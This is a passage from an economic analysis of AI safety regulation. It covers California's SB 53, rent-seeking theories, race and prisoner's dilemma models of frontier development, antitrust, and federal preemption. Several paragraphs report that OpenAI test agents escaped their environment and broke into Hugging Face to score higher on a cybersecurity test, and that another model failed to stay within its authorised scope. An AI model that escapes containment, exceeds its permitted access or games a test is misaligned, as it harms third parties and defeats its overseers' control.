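A company that already bears the cost voluntarily has even more reason to support the rule. Suppose Firm 1 spends 0.02 per unit on safety and Firm 2 spends nothing. Firm 1 earns 0.082 and Firm 2 earns 0.094. A law that requires both to spend 0.02 raises Firm 2's costs but not Firm 1's, so Firm 1's profit rises to 0.086. This is the "level playing field" that Anthropic said SB 53 would create. Anthropic also argued that without the law, developers might cut back on safety and disclosure to compete.

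The example uses costs per unit, but the cost of writing a safety framework hardly depends on how many customers a company has. A fixed cost like this doesn't change how much a company wants to supply, so it helps a competitor only if it drives the company out of the market or keeps it from entering. In the example, Firm 2 would leave only if the fixed cost exceeded its profit of 0.090. Firm 1's profit would then more than double, to about 0.20 before its own fixed cost. The charge that paperwork shuts out competitors is therefore most plausible for competitors with small profits.

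### Bootleggers and Baptists

Companies can raise rivals' costs more easily when they have allies with better motives. The economist Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) illustrates this with laws in the American South that banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers profited because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. The two groups did not have to cooperate, and a politician could please both while talking only about morality.

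The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, applies the theory to AI, casting safety advocates as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers, though it accepts that many advocates are sincere. It argues that intense competition gives developers a strong motive to seek protection. Quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023, and the technical lead has passed among five or six companies. The institute instead proposes private governance through insurers and voluntary standards, which would have to compete for customers. Its article explains why a developer might want to burden its competitors, but does not estimate what a safety law costs a small company.

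SB 53 had the kind of coalition that Yandle described, with support from safety groups, labour unions and one frontier developer, Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in KQED's *Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* that he liked the bill partly because it treated large and small companies differently, and that Anthropic did not want even to "be accused of stifling competition".

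The timing partly supports him. Anthropic endorsed the bill just after lawmakers had exempted companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million from its main duties. A company that wanted to burden small competitors would have preferred to keep the $100 million threshold. But Anthropic's main competitors were OpenAI, Google and Meta, which all had revenue above $500 million. Anthropic would have gained an advantage over them if the bill added much less to its costs than to theirs. By Anthropic's own account, Google and OpenAI already had similar practices, so the difference was probably small.

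OpenAI's later conduct fits the bootlegger theory better. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The next month, the company asked California to add to SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It wanted developers to monitor new models for dangerous behaviour during training and testing, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements.

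OpenAI said that its new safeguards had required a great deal of engineering and computing power. It has already paid for much of this, so it would lose little if the law required the same of others. The cost of monitoring also rises as a company trains more, so it resembles the unit costs in the example more than the cost of a written framework does. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI-control company AI Squared, said that the proposal could create a "moat" around established developers, though he added that the safeguards might also be necessary. His company could well gain customers from such a rule, which makes his criticism more credible.

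OpenAI's proposal would burden start-ups only if the law were extended to smaller companies. Under SB 53's present thresholds, only OpenAI's large competitors would have to match its spending. The break-in is also enough to explain the request, since OpenAI had just learned what unmonitored models could do and needed to reassure regulators.

### Start-ups and companies near the line

The thresholds contradict the claim that these laws shut out start-ups in general. Most start-ups build on other companies' models and never train a model with anything near 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 counts a company as a frontier developer only if the company itself has used or plans to use that much computing power, so a start-up that adapts a Llama model is not covered. A developer above the computing threshold but below the revenue threshold needs only a basic report with each model, covering such matters as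 its release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report serious incidents and follow the whistleblower rules, but the clause on fines applies only to large frontier developers, which are those above both thresholds.

The trade group Chamber of Progress told legislators that SB 53's safety protocols would burden start-ups, but the final text requires only large developers to write them. The group also objected to a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, which is not in the final text. SB 53 also includes a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would lower costs for start-ups and researchers if the state funds it.

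Companies just above the revenue threshold have a stronger complaint. If the full duties cost $5 million a year, a developer whose revenue grows from $490 million to $510 million would spend a quarter of the increase on compliance. The $5 million would be about 1% of its revenue, compared with 0.025% for a developer with $20 billion in revenue. The law also adds together the revenue of affiliated companies, so a small laboratory controlled by a large company may face the full duties.

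Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that laws cover developers based on a company characteristic, such as yearly spending on AI research. They argue that computing thresholds have become unreliable. OpenAI's small o1-mini model outperformed many frontier models at coding but almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ operations. States may also count computing power differently, and companies may keep their models just below a threshold.

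SB 53 bases its threshold on revenue, so a start-up with billions of dollars from investors but no sales faces lighter rules. This protects competition but could leave a dangerous model weakly regulated. A threshold based on spending would cover such a company. The legislature acknowledged in the law that smaller developers might one day pose catastrophic risks.

SB 53 places a lighter burden on open-weight developers, which let others download and modify their models, than SB 1047 would have. It does not make them responsible for preventing harm from modified copies, and the time limit for reporting an incident starts only when the developer discovers it. But if a developer promises in its framework to monitor misuse or switch off a dangerous model, it will find that promise hard to keep once others have copies. An open-weight developer therefore has to promise less, which may make it look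 careless compared with its competitors.

Developers that the law doesn't reach in practice would gain an advantage. Lehane argued that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would benefit from rules that burden American companies. In the two-firm example, if only Firm 1's cost rises by 0.02, its profit falls from 0.090 to 0.082. The argument is weaker against SB 53 than against a costlier law, because large American developers already did much of what SB 53 requires.

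Two bills from California's 2025–26 session would change how AI companies' safety practices are checked, which could affect competition. As introduced, SB 813 would let state-approved private bodies certify AI models, and would give certified developers a defence against some injury claims. Certification would be voluntary, but a company that couldn't afford it would face more legal risk than certified competitors. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and would restrict their conflicts of interest. Registration could make audits more trustworthy, but it would also make them more expensive if few auditors qualified.

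### Safety practices as a substitute for oversight

In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that companies use safety practices and the language around them to avoid oversight, which is nearly the opposite of the bootlegger theory. A developer that tests its own models and publishes the results can present this as a solution, and so steer officials towards voluntary standards that the industry controls.

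SB 53 partly fits this description, because the state judges a company by the company's own framework, and a developer with a vague framework has little to violate. Lehane's letter fits it better, because it offered a voluntary code as a reason not to apply California's own requirements. But the legislature used the voluntary practices that Yew and Judge distrust as the basis for a binding law, and those practices made the law easier to write. A developer that weakens its framework must now publish its reasons.

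### When weak rules backfire

A weak rule can make AI less safe. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist company that adapts it, for example into a medical chatbot. The developer first chooses how much safety to build in, and the specialist can then add more. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue.

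In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If they share the revenue equally, the results are:

| Rule | Safety added by developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist's product must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
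| Developer's model must reach 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Developer's model 0.50, specialist's product 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With no rule, the specialist would add only 0.25 whatever the developer had done, so the developer has a reason to contribute. Once the law makes the specialist reach 0.40, the developer can add nothing and still collect half the revenue. Safety falls, even though the required level looks modest. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 that applies only to the specialist lowers safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that a minimum with this effect exists whenever both companies get a share of the revenue and costs take this form.

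Strict rules for both companies raise safety and both companies' profits. An informal agreement could not achieve this because the specialist would profit from breaking it. Once the developer had reached 0.50, the specialist would earn 0.313 by stopping at 0.75, but only 0.250 by keeping its promise to reach 1.00. The developer would expect this and invest less. A law lets each company rely on the other to comply, so both might sincerely ask for one without wanting to harm a competitor.

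The model may also explain why developers often prefer rules on the uses of AI, as Mistral did in the debate over the EU AI Act. In the model, a weak rule on specialists raises the developer's profit, while a rule on the developer alone lowers it. The state transparency laws apply only to developers, but they resemble the third row only loosely because they require a company to describe its safety measures, not to reach a given level of safety.

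These results depend on customers paying for safety. That is plausible for a medical chatbot that gives fewer wrong answers, but the victims of a biological attack may not be customers of the company whose model helped the attacker. If safety brought in no revenue, neither company would add any voluntarily, so a weak rule could not reduce safety and a strict one could not raise the companies' profits.

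## Calls to slow frontier development: firms that share a danger

Competing developers can want the same law without seeking an advantage over each other, because a catastrophe at one of them could ruin them all. In 2026 the heads of several frontier developers said that the industry was moving too fast, and some asked governments to slow everyone down. Critics suspected that this was marketing or an attempt to form a cartel. Another explanation comes from economic models of a race, in which a company that cares only about profit may sincerely want a limit on its own speed and still refuse to slow down alone.

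### A breach, a letter and two essays

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 made the question urgent. Agents that OpenAI was testing, models that carry out long tasks without supervision, attacked outside systems to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it forced OpenAI to pause its training. Amodei later wrote that less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

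Late that month, employees of frontier developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow everyone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the number of signatories at 1,224 and stressed that they wanted mechanisms for later use, not an immediate slowdown. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, perhaps because of the political climate. Some signatories went further individually. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway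 nuclear chain reaction" and said that survival required a coordinated slowdown.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that the Hugging Face breach had shown what badly controlled agents could do. He proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and that democratic governments then seek an arrangement with China and others. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access.

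Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's state-run Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

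At the end of November, Amodei outlined principles for a law and announced steps Anthropic was taking without one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the details. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. It would wait longer if its safeguards were still inadequate in January. Smaller research projects continued. The company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. It would also test a 14-day wait before using a record-setting new model to make the next generation more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

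### Why two rivals race

Suppose two identical developers compete for a prize worth 100, such as the profits from leading the market. Each can go slowly or race. If both choose the same speed, each has a 50% chance of winning, but if only one races, it wins 80% of the time. A catastrophe costs each firm 200, whichever one causes it. The chance of a catastrophe is 5% if both go slowly, 12% if one races and 20% if both race.

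A firm's payoff is its chance of winning times 100, minus the chance of catastrophe times 200. A lone racer, for example, gets 0.80 × 100 − 0.12 × 200 = 56.

| The firm's own payoff | Rival goes slowly | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm goes slowly | 40 | −4 |
| Firm races | 56 | 10 |

A firm does better by 16 if it races rather than goes slowly when its rival goes slowly, and by 14 when its rival races. Both firms therefore race and get 10 each, although they would get 40 each if both went slowly. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A rule that makes both firms go slowly is worth 30 to each, so self-interest is enough reason for them to want one.

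A company can therefore call for a slowdown and keep racing without being a hypocrite, but the call is also no evidence that the company cares about anyone else. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, who has modelled such races, similarly concludes in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that firms may support common rules because the rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety, not only out of public spirit.

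### Who wants the rule, and who pays for it

The result changes if one firm is ahead, because the leader's position then depends on whether a rule lets its rival catch up. Suppose the leader would win 90% of an open race. It gets 90 − 40 = 50 when both race. A rule that slowed both firms and evened the odds would give it only 40, so it opposes the rule, while its rival would gain 70. But if the rule slowed both firms and preserved the leader's 90% chance, the leader would get 80 and the rival 0, a gain of 30 for each.

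*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, charges that pacing frontier development would protect established companies from newcomers. Heavy paperwork for every developer could do that. A speed limit on only the most capable models would instead help newcomers catch up, since companies further behind could keep going at full speed. Amodei's proposed law is closer to such a limit because it would cover developers at or near the frontier, though a newcomer would face the limit just as it became a serious competitor.

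Two companies can both sincerely support a rule in public and still spend too little between them to get it. If a lobbying campaign costs 35 and the rule is worth 30 to each of two identical firms, neither would pay for the campaign alone. They could split the cost and each come out 12.5 ahead, but free riding can prevent this, as it can among donors to election campaigns.

Now suppose that firms also count harm to other people. If a catastrophe does 8,000 in harm to the rest of the world, a firm that gives this harm a weight *w* of only 0.05 adds 400 to its own loss, for a total of 600.

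| Loss the firm counts | Both slow | Only it races | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40 | 56 | −4 | 10 |
| 300 | 35 | 44 | −16 | −10 |
| 600 | 20 | 8 | −52 | −70 |

At 600, a firm does better by going slowly, whatever its rival does. Two such firms would slow down without a rule, and would want one only to bind other firms. At 300, a firm still races, although it expects to lose if both firms race. Moderate concern for others may therefore not change a company's conduct.

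If one firm counts 600 and its rival only 200, the first goes slowly and the second races. A binding rule would be worth 72 to the first firm, so it would pay the 35 for lobbying on its own. But the rule would now leave the rival 16 worse off. The rival would have wanted the rule if its competitor were equally selfish, but it gains more from being the only one to race. A company known for its restraint can therefore turn its competitors against regulation.

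Concern for others doesn't end free riding either. Suppose two firms are already going slowly, and each counts a catastrophe as a loss of 600. A rule on a third developer that lowered the chance of catastrophe by 8 percentage points would be worth 48 to each of them. Either would pay 35 for the rule if the other refused, but each would prefer that the other paid, because both benefit equally no matter who pays. Anthropic's large share of Public First Action's money would be consistent with free riding by other developers, but they may instead want such rules less.

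### More firms, and rivals who respond

The two-firm example allows only two speeds and one decision, limits that several 2026 papers relax. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but slows the firm down.

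If the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, and the race becomes faster and more dangerous. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, as in the 300 row above. Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago News that a firm outside the race would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win.

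Extra resources for every firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on risk reverses at the same critical number of firms. With few firms, extra computing power can make the race safer because firms spend part of it on safety, so a cap on computing power could backfire. Unilateral promises are also more valuable in this model than in the two-firm example. If one firm can credibly commit to caution, its competitors slow down somewhat too, and all of them may end up better off.

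Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when profit-maximising firms would slow down without a law requiring it. In their model, two firms can change speed at any moment and can see each other's progress. Safety knowledge also advances, but more slowly than the firms can. While the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety knowledge can handle, both firms face a constant or growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

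Their formulas show what the firms stand to gain. Suppose that full-speed progress by both firms raises each one's profit by 8% a year, that the firms discount future profits at 10% a year, and that safety advances at half of full speed. If both firms keep exactly to the pace of safety, each is worth

1 / (0.10 − 0.04) = 16.7

years of current profit. If both race from the point where capability and safety are level, each is worth 1 / (0.10 − 0.08 + *h*), where *h* is the yearly rate of disaster, held constant here.

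| Yearly disaster rate (*h*) | Value of racing | Value of pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| 4% | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 6% | 12.5 | 16.7 |

Below 4%, both firms are better off racing, so they face no dilemma and would have no selfish reason to ask for a rule, even if the public wanted one. When the danger is high enough, pacing is the only equilibrium in which firms respond only to current capabilities, the kind Fudenberg and Koh concentrate on. In between, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.

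Firms can restrain each other in this model because when one speeds up, its rival soon does the same. This restraint fails if firms can hide their progress. The longer a company can keep a new AI model internal, the larger the lead it can build before anyone reacts, and the harder pacing is to sustain. Evaluators inside each company could help if they are allowed to tell competitors or the public what they find. The model leaves out harm to anyone but the firms, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if firms took that harm into account.

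In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much racing speeds up AI development. In the model, three developers each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. When they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates software work on machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule set to maximise the developers' own joint payoff would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%.

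Gan separates two reasons for racing. Each developer bears only part of the danger it creates, and each wants to beat the others to the prize. Making the prize independent of speed would alone close over 90% of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule. It would close less of the gap if developers already bore the full danger they created. Averaged over the two orders in which these changes could be made, competition for the prize accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. One developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

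Gan says these figures are illustrations. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing developers would spend half their computing power on research. The speed of the race is therefore an assumption. The 69 months also represent a far more drastic slowdown than Anthropic's six-week delay. Gan's formula implies that developers would cut the research share from 50% to less than 0.1%, and would still make progress because their computing power doubles every six months.

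### Permission to coordinate

A joint speed limit is an agreement between competitors to hold back their products, which normally raises concerns under US antitrust law. Amodei called some forms of coordination "legally challenging" without government support (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). His plan involves government waivers that would let American developers coordinate on safety without breaking antitrust law (Associated Press, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down*, 2026). *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes the request as permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. OpenAI's third-quarter lobbying report also lists antitrust protection for sharing information among competitors, according to Infobae.

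*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI that predates the 2026 essays, considered four ways for developers to pause when tests found dangerous capabilities: voluntary pauses under public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor whose findings would trigger a pause, and a legal duty to pause. It had already named antitrust law as a particular obstacle. According to the blog AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, the US antitrust agencies later withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, in December 2024. They sought views on new ones in 2026 but had issued none by August, the blog says.

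Officials have good reason to be cautious, because they can't tell from the companies' wish to coordinate whether safety is the reason. In the two-firm example, each firm gains 30 from a joint slowdown, all of it from the lower risk of catastrophe. If the agreement also reduced competition for customers and so raised the prize from 100 to 120, each firm would gain 40. It would gain 10 even if there were no danger. A narrow waiver that covered testing and training speed but not prices or customers, with a government observer at the meetings, would remove some of the doubt about their motives.

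A waiver also wouldn't make anyone keep the agreement. Each firm in the example could gain 16 by promising to go slowly and then secretly racing, and companies that never signed could continue as before. Amodei wrote that regulation is the most effective method because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

Antitrust law is a weaker excuse for not lobbying together. Since the Supreme Court's 1961 decision in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight*, American competitors have been free to lobby jointly for a law, even one that would restrict competition. Frontier developers could therefore campaign together for a binding limit on the pace of development without an antitrust waiver. If they don't, the more likely reasons are free riding and disagreement about who would lose from the limit.

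### Statements and costly acts

A company gives up little by saying that the industry should slow down, and may win public trust, but it loses time and sales if it delays a model. The companies' own conduct only loosely matches their 2026 statements.

| Company | What its leader said | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Developers must slow down | Delayed pretraining by at least six weeks and moved staff to safety work |
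| OpenAI | "We need to pace the frontier" | Paused training after the breach and later shelved a release |
| Google DeepMind | Supported pacing | No slowdown reported alongside the statement |
| xAI | "Dario is right" | No slowdown reported alongside the statement |
| Meta | Implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary | Delayed its Muse model |

OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Meta's leader was the least sympathetic to pacing but reported a delay of his own. xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its infrastructure and AI development, according to Outlook India, so Musk's three-word statement is hard to count as a plan to slow down.

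An act reveals something about a company's motives only if a company with worse motives would not have done the same, an idea that Michael Spence developed in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Suppose a delay costs a developer $10 million. If the resulting public trust and friendlier officials are worth $12 million to the developer, it would delay even if it had no interest in safety. If they are worth only $4 million, it would delay only if it valued the extra safety at more than $6 million.

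Outsiders can't measure these amounts for Anthropic. Its delay served partly to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, whose theft would hurt its business. The delay may also have lost it little business if competitors were not close behind. OpenAI had to repair its test systems after the breach regardless of its views on pacing, though shelving a nearly finished product was probably expensive. Firms can have a selfish reason to wait even without a breach. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that the advantage of being first can make firms release AI too early, but that firms may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments at no cost.

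Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to follow its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. He also finds that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying one evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. That is a real expense for Anthropic, but it also gives Accenture a reason not to upset such a large client.

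Anthropic has withdrawn one of its promises, which is the strongest evidence against reading too much into them. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety plan, had committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 a new version dropped this commitment. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also cited the lack of political support for regulation and said that no company could achieve some safeguards alone.

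The commercial part of this reasoning fits the two-firm example, in which slowing down against a racing rival turns a payoff of 10 into −4. The safety part holds only if the remaining developer would be more dangerous alone than both are together. In the example, a lone pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 12%, and in Gan's model it also lowers the risk somewhat. A pause could increase the risk if the careful company's research and the example it sets make its rivals safer, but a company that wanted to keep racing would make the same argument.

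The November delay is consistent with the new policy, because Anthropic may have had the lead that the policy requires. In Alberto's view, Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier by then. But a promise that applies only when a company is ahead gives no protection in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

### Do only profit-maximisers stay at the frontier?

Some people conclude from such retreats that only companies that act as if profit were all that mattered will stay at the frontier, whatever their leaders believe. Frontier models are enormously expensive, and investors give the most money to companies that promise the highest return. A developer that gives up profit for safety can buy fewer chips and hire fewer researchers, so it falls behind. Armen Alchian made the general argument in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). If it holds for AI, officials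 can set *w*, the weight on harm to others, at zero for every frontier developer.

Joe Benton, who left an Anthropic safety team in September, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are "trapped in a race" in which "less conscientious people take their place" if they stop, the Associated Press reports.

Ownership gives some companies room to resist. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public interest against shareholders' returns, and its founders set up a trust with no financial stake to choose a majority of the board. A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's board, although Microsoft owns roughly 27% of the company. These arrangements permit restraint but don't require it. Zuckerberg has perhaps the most freedom, because he controls most of the votes at Meta and other shareholders can't remove him, yet he saw no need for an industry-wide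 slowdown.

Employees put more direct pressure on the companies. Few people can build frontier models, and more than a thousand employees of the companies that build them signed the July letter. Amodei says that when a responsible practice leads recruits to choose Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies, he says, then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top".

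If Amodei is right, safety partly pays for itself, so even a company that wanted only profit would provide some. For example, it would accept a delay that cost 20 in lost sales but prevented resignations that would have cost 25. Staff pressure is therefore a reason to expect safer conduct from frontier developers, but it isn't evidence that their owners care about the public. The pressure can also weaken when worried researchers resign, as Benton did, because those who remain may be less inclined to object.

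Selection also takes time. If one company doubles in size every year and an otherwise equal one grows by 90% because it spends more on safety, the second is still 77% as large after five years. Investors who value its reputation may keep it in business longer. The selection argument is stronger if the first developer to reach some threshold takes most of the market, because even a small delay could then be decisive.

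The pauses of 2026 show that a company can slow down for weeks and remain at the frontier, but not that it could do so for years. Anthropic's withdrawn pledge suggests that its leaders doubted this was possible. Competition probably limits how much a developer can sacrifice but does not eliminate its concern for others.

Lobbying may be a better test of that concern than speeches or training schedules. In the two-firm example, a firm that counts the loss as 200 and one that counts it as 300 both race, and both say they want a rule. But the rule is worth 30 to the first and 45 to the second, so only the second would pay 35 for the campaign on its own. The test works only for firms with equal prospects, because a company that expected to lose an open race would also pay to even the odds.

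## The fight over a federal law: companies choose who regulates them

Companies that lobby over safety rules can try to change who makes the rules as well as how strict they are. In the United States, the rules would mainly come from either Congress or the states. From 2023, several frontier developers asked for a national law, and federal politicians repeatedly tried to block state laws. By the start of December 2026, Congress had neither passed a national law nor blocked the state ones. OpenAI and Anthropic made their most detailed requests for a national law after states had begun to regulate them. They may have wanted to escape stricter state rules, or they may have become more worried about their own models.

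### A ban on state laws with nothing in its place

When Altman asked Congress for a federal licensing agency in May 2023, no state had a law on frontier models. By August 2024 California was close to passing SB 1047, and OpenAI argued that regulation should be left to the federal government. In March 2025 the company asked for relief from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with federal agencies, as part of its proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that states considered about 600 AI bills in 2024 and enacted about 100.

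That spring, Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to Trump's main tax and spending bill. It would have removed state rules without putting federal ones in their place. Albergotti reports that Anthropic lobbied members of Congress against it, which angered White House staff. In June, Amodei asked for federal transparency rules instead of a moratorium, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*.

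The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the moratorium, and an attempt to attach a similar measure to the yearly defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The margin overstates opposition to the moratorium, because Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed it, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

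Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws without going through Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some funding under a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. The technology industry welcomed the order, but attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected to the administration's campaign against state laws. By June 2026 the campaign had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Illinois enacted its frontier AI law in July 2026, despite the campaign.

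The policy analyst Dean Ball proposed a compromise in *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a draft statute that combined transparency duties with a three-year "national learning period" to prevent a patchwork of state rules. Later federal bills contained a similar compromise.

### When a firm prefers a federal law

Suppose that state rules cost a firm $10 million a year. With probability *p*, the states will adopt stricter rules that cost it $30 million instead. A federal law that replaced all state rules would cost it $15 million. Without the federal law, the firm expects to pay

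10(1 − *p*) + 30*p* = 10 + 20*p*

At *p* = 0.5 this is 20, so the firm supports the federal law. At *p* = 0.1 it is only 12, so the firm opposes the law. The firm changes sides at *p* = 0.25, even though its values and the law's contents stay the same.

The result depends on whether the federal law preempts state laws. If it only sets a minimum, states can still pass stricter rules, and the firm pays 30 if they do and 15 if they don't.

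| Chance of stricter state rules (*p*) | No federal law | Federal law that replaces state rules | Federal law that sets a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 15 | 16.5 |
| 0.25 | 15 | 15 | 18.75 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 15 | 22.5 |
| 0.9 | 28 | 15 | 28.5 |

A federal minimum costs the firm more than no federal law whenever *p* is below 1, so a firm that only wants to reduce its compliance costs would never support one. At *p* = 0.5, a firm would support a minimum only if it valued the other effects, such as greater safety or higher costs for rivals, at more than 2.5.

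The threat of state rules also affects how strict a federal law can be. The firm would accept a federal replacement that costs up to 10 + 20*p*, which is 12 at *p* = 0.1 and 20 at *p* = 0.5. If Congress first banned state rules, the firm would have no reason to accept any federal duty. This is a good argument for Anthropic's 2025 position that Congress should not block state laws before replacing them.

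The moratorium would have reduced the firm's cost to zero, saving it 20 at *p* = 0.5. Anthropic lobbied against it, so it was probably not just trying to minimise its own costs. But Anthropic already followed many of the practices that states were considering, so it may have expected the moratorium to save its rivals more than it would save Anthropic.

### The proposals of 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would accept preemption, according to the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank. Trahan said the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to act.

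The draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build models, but not how people use them. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), two technology trade groups supported it, while Public Citizen and the labour federation AFL-CIO criticised the clause preempting state law. The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Some industry groups also opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

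OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for federal rules that month. OpenAI's plan included tests for severe risks, outside audits and conditions on government purchases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that the most important requirements in OpenAI's plan relied on testing methods that did not yet exist. If so, the rules would demand little of developers until those methods were available.

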